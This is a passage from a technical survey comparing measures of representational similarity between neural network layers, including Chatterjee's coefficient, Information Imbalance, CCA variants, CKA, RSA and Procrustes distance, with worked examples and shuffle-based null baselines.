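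Chatterjee's coefficient does better on relationships that oscillate. Among 4,381 yeast genes measured at 23 time points, it picked out 215 that four other tests missed, and the ones Chatterjee plotted clearly rose and fell in cycles. He notes that low power matters mainly in small samples. In *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, Yin (2026) proposed a variant that controlled false positives better in simulations.

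Any test for an arbitrary function has a more basic limit. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is the fractional part of 1,000,000X. Y is a function of X, so ξ = 1. But among 1,000 inputs, adjacent values of X are about 0.001 apart, and Y runs through its whole range about 1,000 times between them. The data look just like samples of two independent variables, so ξₙ will be near 0.

Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, prove that for any test whose statistic depends continuously on the data, at every sample size, there is an exact function that the test detects hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. Similarly, if a 95% confidence interval for ξ has continuous endpoints and is valid for every continuous distribution, it must contain every value from the true ξ up to 1 at least 90% of the time. No sample can therefore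 rule out that Y is an exact function of X unless we assume something about the function.

*On continuity of Chatterjee's rank correlation and related dependence measures* (2025) shows that ξ is continuous in many standard families of distributions, including elliptical ones such as the Gaussian, under some regularity conditions. In practice, the coefficient tests for functions that vary slowly compared with the spacing of the inputs. It is therefore less general than its limit suggests, but more useful for comparing networks because it excludes most lookup tables. *Correlations with tailored extremal properties* (2020) makes this restriction explicit by defining coefficients that reach their maximum only if the function belongs to a class chosen in advance.

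### Information Imbalance

To compare two whole layers at once, one can rank distances instead of values. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, take each input's nearest neighbor in A and ask where it ranks among that input's neighbors in B. If input 12 is closest to input 40 in A, and input 40 is the third-closest to input 12 in B, the rank is 3. The Information Imbalance is the average of these ranks, scaled by the number of inputs N:

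Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × average of rᴮ(i,j) over all pairs with rᴬ(i,j) = 1

Here rᴬ(i,j) is the rank of input j among the neighbors of input i in A, and rᴮ(i,j) is the same for B. If A carries no information about B, nearest neighbors in A have an average rank of about N/2 in B, and Δ is about 1. If they are also very close in B, Δ is near 0. A low Δ means a close relationship, unlike Chatterjee's coefficient, which is high when the relationship is close.

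Information Imbalance also depends on direction. When A holds X and B holds X², inputs that are close in A are always close in B, so Δ(A→B) is about 0. Nearest neighbors in B have X values of opposite sign half the time, and these can be far apart in A. The average rank gives Δ(B→A) = 2/3. The direction with the lower value starts from the more informative layer, because that layer's neighborhoods predict the other's but not the reverse.

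Glielmo and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Δ(A→B) | Δ(B→A) | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | near 0 | equivalent |
| near 0 | high | A contains B's information |
| intermediate | intermediate | each has something the other lacks |
| near 1 | near 1 | independent |

They illustrated the cases with three independent Gaussian coordinates, x, y and z, where z varied only a tenth as much as the others. The results correctly showed that the full space contains x and that x and y are independent. However, the pair (x, y) also counted as practically equivalent to all three coordinates, even though z is independent of both. Like the geometric scores discussed earlier, Information Imbalance can miss a variable that barely affects distances, so values near zero in both directions do not prove that each space determines the other.

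The software package *DADApy* (2022) computes Information Imbalance and neighborhood overlap, a symmetric score that counts the nearest neighbors two spaces share.

### Conditional copula entropy

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, use a related statistic that they can calculate exactly for some simple networks. They convert the distance between two inputs in each layer to a percentile, written c_A or c_B, which runs from 0 for the smallest distances to 1 for the largest. These are called copula variables. The conditional copula entropy (CCE) is

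CCE(A→B) = −lim H(c_B | c_A = η) as η → 0

H is the continuous version of entropy, which is zero for a uniform variable between 0 and 1 and negative for a more concentrated one. If closeness in A is unrelated to distance in B, c_B is uniform and the CCE is zero. The CCE rises as c_B concentrates more tightly on particular values and, unlike Information Imbalance, has no upper limit.

To estimate it, Umar and Laio find each input's nearest neighbor in A and record its rank in B, as for Information Imbalance. They divide the possible ranks into M ≈ √N equal bins and calculate

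CCE(A→B) ≈ log M + Σ p log p

where p is the share of the recorded ranks in each bin. The estimate can't exceed log M, which is 4.6 nats for 10,000 inputs.

The exact CCE can be infinite even when A does not determine B. In the X² example, half of the nearest neighbors in B are also extremely close in A, which is enough to make the CCE infinite in both directions. With 10,000 inputs, the binned estimate would be about 4.6 nats from X to X² and about 1.7 nats from X² to X. These estimates still differ by direction, but both depend on the number of bins.

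### How noise and training data affect shared neighbors

Umar and Laio used the CCE to study how similar two networks become when they learn the same task from different data. In their simplest setting, a "teacher" produces each label as a weighted sum of 200 random input coordinates, plus noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. Two linear "student" networks with 100 hidden units learn from separate sets of n examples.

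When students like these start from small weights, all their hidden units learn multiples of the same weighted sum. Each hidden layer is therefore effectively one number per input, and the CCE depends only on the correlation ρ between the two students' numbers:

CCE = −½ log(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

With α = n/200 as the number of examples per input dimension, Umar and Laio derive

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

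ρ = α SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

Their derivation assumes that both training sets have the same principal directions, in which case the second formula shouldn't have the extra α. The extra α is correct if each training set covers its own random set of directions, as independent samples would. The first formula holds in both cases.

These formulas give the following values:

| Training examples | ρ (SNR 1) | CCE (SNR 1) | ρ (SNR 5) | CCE (SNR 5) |
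|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.0002 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.1 |

Less noise always makes the students more alike, but more data does not always do so. At 200 examples, the interpolation threshold, the students have just enough freedom to fit every noisy label exactly. Some directions in the input hardly vary across the training set, so fitting the noise along them requires very large weights. Each student's hidden layer then mostly reflects the noise in its own labels. Umar and Laio's simulations, averaged over 50 runs, agreed with the theory.

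They found the same pattern in networks with 20 ReLU units, except that the CCE at the threshold was low instead of zero. They also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, or on smaller subsets of those halves, after replacing some labels with random ones. Alignment in the second-to-last layer fell as the share of random labels rose, and again dipped near the threshold. Each pair started from the same initial weights, so the result may not carry over to networks with different seeds. Random labels could also spread a layer's activations over more dimensions, which would make neighbors harder to predict. Dimension can't explain the linear result, where the hidden layers are always effectively one-dimensional.

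Umar and Laio conclude that alignment is separate from generalization error, the error on new data. With more than 200 examples, their linear students had the same error at every SNR, but their alignment changed with SNR. However, this result depends on measuring error in absolute units. If e is the error beyond the unavoidable noise, as a fraction of the signal's variance, then e = 1/((α − 1) SNR) and ρ = 1/(1 + e), so students with lower relative error are always more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers that had nearly equal loss but differently arranged clusters, which is clearer evidence that performance and alignment can differ.

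Umar and Laio also compared a linear and a ReLU network trained on the same examples. The linear network had the lower error except near its interpolation threshold, but the ReLU layer predicted the linear layer's neighbors better than the linear layer predicted the ReLU layer's. They take this to mean that the ReLU network learned a more informative representation. A simpler explanation is that the linear layer is effectively one-dimensional, so any layer that keeps several dimensions of the input has an advantage. Repeating the comparison with an untrained ReLU layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

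### What shared neighbors can show

If nearest neighbors in A are reliably close in B, we can predict B's activations for a new input by finding its nearest neighbor in A and copying that neighbor's activations in B. This is good evidence that the map from A to B is roughly continuous at the scale of the sample. The map can be complicated. Glielmo and colleagues found that Information Imbalance picks the right variable even for points on a spiral, where a linear test would struggle. The map can also be inexact, since small errors and low-variance variables hardly change the ranks. Even two untrained networks can preserve many of the same neighborhoods, because layers with random weights are usually continuous functions of the input.

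Low scores are harder to interpret because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. If a layer has 1,000 independent Gaussian neurons with variance 1, two random inputs are about 45 units apart, with a standard deviation of only 1. Among 1,000 inputs, an input's nearest neighbor is still about 42 units away. Stretching some coordinates or adding a little noise can easily change which input is nearest, even when the two layers determine each other.

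Irrelevant neurons have a similar effect. Suppose Y is the first of those 1,000 neurons, so the true value of Azadkia and Chatterjee's coefficient is 1. The other 999 neurons almost entirely determine which inputs are neighbors, and by a rough calculation the estimate from 1,000 inputs would be below 0.1. Testing the neurons one at a time would find the match, but this doesn't help if Y is spread across hundreds of neurons.

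Real activations usually have far fewer effective dimensions than neurons, which makes the problem less severe. Han and Huang cite earlier work showing that the convergence rate of the nearest-neighbor coefficient, like its variance, adapts to the dimension of the surface the data lie on. To check a particular layer, a researcher can split its neurons into two random halves and calculate the Information Imbalance between them. If the halves of a single layer can't predict each other's neighbors, a poor score between two networks is not evidence that their variables differ.

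## Geometric measures: CCA, SVCCA, CKA, Procrustes and nearest neighbours

Researchers more often compare layers with geometric measures, which turn two matrices of activations into one score. Here X and Y are the two matrices, and row i of each holds the activations for the same input, for n inputs in total. Each column has its mean subtracted unless stated otherwise.

Two small examples show how the measures differ. Let a, b and c be independent variables with variance 1.

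- **Rescaled pair:** X = (a, b) and Y = (10a, b). Each layer determines the other, since we only have to multiply or divide one neuron by 10.
- **Mismatched pair:** X = (10a, b) and Y = (10a, c). The layers share a, but nothing in Y helps to predict b.

A test of determination should give the rescaled pair a perfect score and the mismatched pair a lower one. The scores below apply when the number of inputs is very large.

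### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv) over all weight vectors w and v

It then looks for the most strongly correlated sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower layer has no dimensions left. The calculation has three steps:

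1. Whiten each layer, which means mixing and rescaling its neurons until they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every whitened neuron of X and every whitened neuron of Y.
3. Find the singular values of this table. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.

The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares.

CCA scores both pairs correctly. Whitening removes the effect of any invertible linear map, so the rescaled pair scores 1. In the mismatched pair, the canonical correlations are 1 (for a) and 0 (for b and c), so the average is 0.5.

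If two layers have the same width and there are many more inputs than neurons, a CCA score of 1 means each layer is a linear function of the other. If the widths differ, it means only that the narrower layer is a linear function of the wider one. For example, network A from the first section (codes 0 to 3) and network C (the same codes in binary) score 1, even though no linear map recovers C from A. CCA can also miss nonlinear relationships completely.

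### SVCCA and PWCCA

A plain average counts every direction equally, including directions that are mostly noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, give an example with a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that both contain it. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one and useful features in the other, but CCA gives both the same score.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first finds each layer's principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which its activations vary most. It keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, applies CCA to those, and averages the correlations. In one image classifier, 25 directions chosen with SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer, which suggests that many directions are unnecessary.

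But SVCCA discards directions that vary little, whether or not they are noise. In the mismatched pair, 10a accounts for 100 of the 101 units of variance, or 99.01%, so SVCCA drops b and c, and the score is a perfect 1. The paper's appendix gives a slightly different rule, which adds up singular values (proportional to standard deviations) instead of variances. By that rule, 10a accounts for only 10/11 of the total, so SVCCA keeps b and c, and the score is 0.5.

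Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested how much a principal component's size matters by passing one network's activations to another through a narrow linear layer. They found that a component's size did not correspond directly to how much information it carried.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but gives some more weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many canonical correlations kept changing after a network's performance had stopped improving, and suspected that those directions were noise. They weight each correlation by how strongly its direction hᵢ is present in X's neurons xⱼ:

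PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

In the mismatched pair, a has a weight of 10 and b has a weight of 1, so the score is 10/11, or 0.91. When Morcos and colleagues added unshared dimensions to synthetic data, the plain average fell, while PWCCA stayed fairly steady. That steadiness is an advantage if the extra dimensions are noise, but not if they are variables that the other network lacks. The PWCCA score can also change when X and Y swap places, because the weights come only from X.

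### Why wide layers defeat CCA

Kornblith and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that no score can be both invariant to every invertible linear map and informative about very wide layers. Suppose X and Y each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and that the n activation vectors in each layer are linearly independent. A linear map can then send each of X's vectors wherever we like without constraining the others, so some invertible matrix A gives XA = Y. If a score s is invariant to such maps, then for any third layer Z,

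s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

All such layers therefore get the same score. With 1,000 images and two layers of 4,096 neurons, CCA normally gives a perfect score even if someone shuffles the rows of Y, because the matrix A is a linear version of the giant lookup table.

Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance because replacing X by XA and the next layer's weights W by A⁻¹W leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such changes do affect training, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance. They also found that networks trained from different seeds had similar large principal components. CCA ignores the size of the components, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest.

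Which argument is stronger depends on the question. If we want to test whether Y linearly determines b, the score should be invariant to linear maps, because multiplying b by 10 doesn't make it easier or harder to recover from Y. The theorem then means we need many more inputs than neurons, or a test on inputs that we didn't use to fit the map. If we want to know whether two networks give the same variables the same prominence, the score should depend on variance.

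### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead. For each network, linear CKA uses the table of dot products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. It treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and finds the cosine of the angle between them. The same value can be calculated from the neurons:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

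Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of YᵀX is the covariance of one neuron in Y with one neuron in X, times a constant that cancels out.

In the rescaled pair, the covariances are 10 for a and 1 for b, so the numerator is 10² + 1² = 101. The denominator is √2 × √10,001, so CKA is about 0.71. In the mismatched pair, only a has a nonzero covariance, which is 100, so CKA is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. CKA therefore gives a much higher score to a pair of layers that don't determine each other than to a pair that do.

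To see why, let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal components of X and Y, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be their variances. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Mean squared CCA uses the same sum without the variances. With the variances included, the match on a in the mismatched pair has a weight of 100 × 100 = 10,000, while a match between b and c would have a weight of 1.

Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the directions the two networks shared were mainly those with the highest variance. In a 64-neuron layer near the output, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA in that layer could come almost entirely from the class labels.

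Kernel CKA replaces the dot products with another measure of similarity between inputs. If K and L are the tables for the two networks and H is the matrix that subtracts averages,

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is close to zero for inputs that are much further apart than σ. It can pick up nonlinear relationships that linear CKA misses, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both in most of their experiments.

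### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings with models that had no units in common. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, describe the usual procedure:

1. In each network, calculate the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 inputs give 499,500 distances.
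2. List the distances from both networks in the same order.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists, usually Spearman's rank correlation.

RSA(X, Y) = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

With Euclidean distance, RSA gives more weight to high-variance directions, for much the same reason as CKA. In the mismatched pair, the squared distance between two inputs in X is 100 times the squared difference in a, plus the squared difference in b, so b contributes only about 1% of it on average. If a, b and c are Gaussian, the ordinary correlation between the two lists of squared distances equals linear CKA, so it is 0.71 for the rescaled pair and 0.9999 for the mismatched pair.

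The original version of RSA used one minus the correlation between two activation vectors as the distance. This distance is not invariant to rotation, because correlation subtracts the average of each vector's entries, and rotating a vector can change that average. Two studies that both report "RSA" but use different distances may therefore disagree about which layers are equivalent.

### Procrustes distance

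The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between the two layers after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

When we expand the square, Q appears only in the term −2 tr(XᵀYQ). If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ is a singular value decomposition, this term is lowest when Q = VUᵀ. The result is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. Researchers can use this formula even if the layers have different widths. The distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, but the related angle θ does not:

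cos θ = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The cosine of the Procrustes angle is 11/(√2 × √101), or 0.77, for the rescaled pair and 100/101, or 0.99, for the mismatched pair. This order is also wrong, but a has less influence on the Procrustes angle than on CKA. The Procrustes angle weights the match on a by 10 × 10 = 100, because it uses standard deviations where CKA uses variances.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, recommend Procrustes measures because they satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from X to Y is never more than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. The distance 1 − CKA breaks this rule. If X = a, Y = b and Z = (a, b), then X and Y are both 0.29 from Z but 1 from each other. This matters when clustering networks, because two networks close to a third could have nothing in common. Using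 the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance fixes the problem in this example, since 45° + 45° = 90°.

A stricter version of the Procrustes distance allows only reorderings of the neurons instead of all rotations, so it tests whether individual neurons match. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends this version to layers of different widths. The ordinary Procrustes distance is more relevant to what a linear probe can read. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, for suitably normalized layers, this distance bounds how much linear readouts can differ on average.

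### Mutual nearest neighbors

The last measure ignores all but the closest inputs. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbors in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and count how many appear in both sets:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this score with k = 10 and about 1,000 inputs to argue that capable networks are becoming more alike. They tried CKA first, but it showed only a very weak trend. They argued that CKA is too strict because it also compares the similarities of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to smaller and smaller neighborhoods, the trend became clearer.

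A rough calculation for Gaussian variables, using Euclidean distance and k = 10, gives the rescaled pair a score of only about 0.4. Multiplying a by 10 changes which inputs are closest, and adding inputs doesn't raise the score. The mismatched pair scores about 0.3 with 1,000 inputs but about 0.03 with 100,000. With more inputs, the nearest neighbors get closer, so small differences in b and c have more effect on which inputs are nearest. CKA stays at 0.9999 however many inputs there are.

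The number of inputs also matters for real networks. Huh and colleagues compared language models given captions with vision models given the matching pictures, and found that better language models shared more neighbors with the vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million picture-caption pairs and found a much weaker trend. This suggests that language and vision models agree more on broad categories than on finer distinctions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative enough, although language and vision models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

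### Comparing the measures

Reordering the neurons never changes any of these scores. They differ in which other changes they ignore:

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling the whole layer | Adding a constant to each neuron | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | second layer only | yes | yes | second layer only |
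| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RBF CKA | yes | if σ scales with the distances | yes | no |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA, correlation distance | no | yes | only if the constants are equal | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | yes | no |
| Procrustes angle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual neighbors, Euclidean | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual neighbors, cosine | yes | yes | no | no |

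The table is for versions of CCA, CKA and Procrustes that subtract each neuron's average first, and versions of RSA and mutual neighbors that do not. It differs from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues in two places. Reordering the neurons only changes the order of a sum in PWCCA, so the result stays the same, but they list PWCCA as sensitive to the order. Adding constants leaves correlation-based RSA unchanged only if every neuron gets the same constant, but they list it as unaffected without that condition.

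These measures can still change with the choice of inputs. In a study of speech models, Khaous and Wisniewski found that comparing different vowels changed the gap between two representations by more than twice the size of the gap they were trying to measure.

For the two example pairs, the scores are:

| Measure | Rescaled pair | Mismatched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Does each layer determine the other? | yes | no |
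| CCA (mean) | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| RSA (correlation of squared distances) | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes (cosine of the angle) | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Mutual neighbors (k = 10, n = 1,000) | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |

For CKA and the Procrustes angle, only a perfect score guarantees that each layer determines the other.

The examples are deliberately extreme. Huh and colleagues compared 78 real vision models and found that most measures ranked pairs of them similarly. But two measures can agree because both give most weight to the same few directions, so their agreement doesn't rule out differences in low-variance variables.

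### Matching layers across random seeds

CKA became popular partly because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues published in 2019. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same position. They ran the same test on ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, taking the activations at four points within each sublayer.

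| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers (range over the four points) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA (mean squared) | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

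In the image classifiers, linear CKA matched corresponding layers almost perfectly, while CCA and its variants did little or no better than guessing at random among the nine layers tested, which would be right about 11% of the time. SVCCA failed to match the layers at any truncation threshold.

In the less well-known transformer results, CCA matched most layers correctly and did better than linear CKA at three of the four points. CCA probably did better here than on the image classifiers because the layers were narrower relative to the number of inputs. An early layer of the classifier has 16,384 neurons if we count each position in the image as a separate neuron, and the comparison used 50,000 images. The transformer comparison used 75,804 tokens, and its layers were far narrower. CCA's failure on the image classifiers is therefore good evidence against using it with too few inputs for the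 layer's width, but weak evidence against using it in general.

The test also assumes that layers at the same position should be the most similar, which is reasonable for a measure of geometry. But if every layer gave each input its own vector, a perfect measure of whether one layer determines another would fail the test, because it would give every pair of layers the same score. The test therefore shows that CKA can detect a layer's typical geometry, but not that it can detect shared variables.

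Chen, Lu and colleagues repeated the test with 500 images in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective* (2021). RBF CKA matched layers more accurately when they kept only each image's strongest similarities to other images. They also proposed a score based on these links, and its accuracy fell by less than 6 percentage points when they reduced the links from ten per image to one. Much of the geometry that identifies a layer therefore seems to be in each image's closest neighbors.

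### When a geometric score is enough

These measures are quick to compute. Linear CKA on 10,000 inputs and two layers of 1,000 neurons takes about 30 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. There is also no predictor to train, so a low score can't be the result of failed training, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer. By contrast, the trained critics used to estimate mutual information sometimes gave different signs on different machines. Williams and colleagues applied their measures to a collection of 432,000 network designs, for which training a separate map for every pair would have been impractical.

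Except for PWCCA and linear regression, the measures in the tables are also symmetric, which is convenient for clustering but means they can't show which layer determines the other. If X = (a, b) and Y = a, then X determines Y, but Y does not determine X. Linear CKA for this pair is 0.71, the same as for the rescaled pair, where each layer determines the other.

Geometric scores are most useful for broad comparisons across many networks, especially when measures with different invariances agree. For example, Morcos and colleagues found with PWCCA that wider image classifiers were more alike across seeds, and Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA. To make the comparison fairer, Morcos and colleagues used 128 randomly chosen channels from every network, whatever its width. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on two different image datasets had similar early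 layers, and that trained and untrained networks were much less alike. However, raw scores are not directly comparable between models of different sizes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that using wider layers and searching more pairs of layers for the best match can each raise the score of unrelated networks.

To check whether variance drives a result, a researcher can whiten the layers by different amounts before calculating the Procrustes angle. Williams and colleagues define a setting α, where α = 1 leaves the layers unwhitened and α = 0 whitens them fully. At α = 0, the cosine of the angle is the mean CCA correlation. As α goes from 1 to 0, the cosine rises from 0.77 to 1 for the rescaled pair and falls from 0.99 to 0.5 for the mismatched pair. A rise suggests the layers share variables at different scales, and a fall suggests they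 match mainly in their highest-variance directions. Whitening also amplifies noise in low-variance directions, so a fall is convincing only if two halves of the inputs give similar results.

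## Null tests: similarity scores between unrelated representations

A similarity score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what score two unrelated layers would get. We can estimate this by shuffling the rows of one matrix, which removes the link between the networks but keeps each layer's geometry. The average score over many shuffles is the null baseline. With 1,024 inputs, this baseline is about 0.01 for mutual nearest neighbors (k = 10), but it can range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 for linear CKA.

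### The effect of width

Suppose X has d_X neurons, Y has d_Y, and all of them are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between a neuron in X and a neuron in Y is zero, but the covariance measured on n inputs varies around zero with a variance of 1/(n − 1). Adding up the squares over all pairs of neurons gives an expected total of

d_X d_Y / (n − 1)

as Gröger and colleagues prove. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons in each layer, a typical covariance is only about 0.03, but there are over a million of them, and their squares add up to about 1,025.

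This total is the numerator of linear CKA, up to a constant that cancels. The denominator contains the same kind of total within each layer. If both layers have d neurons, each has d variances of about 1, which contribute d, and about d² chance covariances between different neurons, which contribute d²/n. Therefore

CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

Two unrelated layers of 1,024 neurons have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the CKA of unrelated layers with different widths. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. By their formula, CKA between these unrelated matrices should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases.

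The baseline for mutual nearest neighbors is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. After shuffling, an input's k neighbors in Y are a random choice from the other n − 1 inputs, so on average k²/(n − 1) of them are also neighbors in X. The score is this count divided by k.

| Inputs | Neurons per layer | Linear CKA | Mutual neighbors (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
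| 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The CKA values in the table are for independent neurons, while neurons in real layers are correlated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles:

√(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1), where D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here the λ are the variances of a layer's principal components over the n inputs, and D is the layer's effective dimension. If two layers of 4,096 neurons each have an effective dimension of 20, their baseline on 1,024 inputs is 0.02, compared with 0.8 if the neurons were independent. A layer's width alone is therefore not enough to tell how inflated a published CKA score is.

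The inflation also affects layers that are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers have a true CKA of, say, 0.25, and we keep widening them without adding inputs, the measured CKA can climb to 1. In their simulations, the Procrustes score also rose with width, and PWCCA approached its maximum once there were about as many neurons as inputs, while RSA stayed near zero.

### Debiased CKA

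The diagonals of the two tables of dot products inflate CKA. A diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's vector with itself, so it is always positive, and in a wide layer of independent neurons it is far larger than the entries around it. Two such tables therefore look alike however we order the inputs. RSA avoids this because it never compares an input with itself.

Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the averages to match, and it can be slightly negative. Shi and colleagues show that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Kornblith and colleagues described this correction in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that publications kept using the ordinary version.

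Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who looked at the same pictures, using 720 pictures for brain scans (fMRI) and 1,854 for magnetic recordings (MEG). Shuffling the order of the recordings lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI and did not lower it for MEG, so nearly all of each score was baseline. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for fMRI in the correct order. It also recovered a known pattern that ordinary CKA had hidden, in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later ones.

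Shuffled recordings and random numbers gave different ordinary CKA scores, so Murphy and colleagues suspected that ordinary CKA responds to some general structure in brain data. Shi and colleagues' formula offers a simpler explanation, in which the baseline for a given model layer and number of inputs depends only on the effective dimension of the data compared with that layer. Shuffling a recording preserves its effective dimension, whereas random numbers of the same size have a higher one.

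Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that it corrects for having a sample of inputs but not for having a sample of neurons. If we record q neurons from each of two large populations with effective dimension D, it shrinks the true value by a factor of about

1 / (1 + (D − 1)/q)

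Two perfectly aligned populations of dimension 300 would score only 0.40 if we sampled 200 neurons from each. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling. Correcting for neuron sampling matters for brain recordings, and for researchers who pick a random subset of neurons from each network to make the widths equal. It isn't needed when we record a whole layer.

Some recent papers take these precautions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA as its main measure because of the inflation. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) also runs a shuffled control, with 25,000 inputs and layers of up to 2,048 neurons, and reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054.

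### Searching for the best layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is above average. Gröger and colleagues show that for M pairs of unrelated layers, the expected maximum is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ and σ describe the average and spread of the chance scores and C is a constant. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 (two models with 2 layers each) would be about 1 standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 16,384 (128 layers each) about 4. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller.

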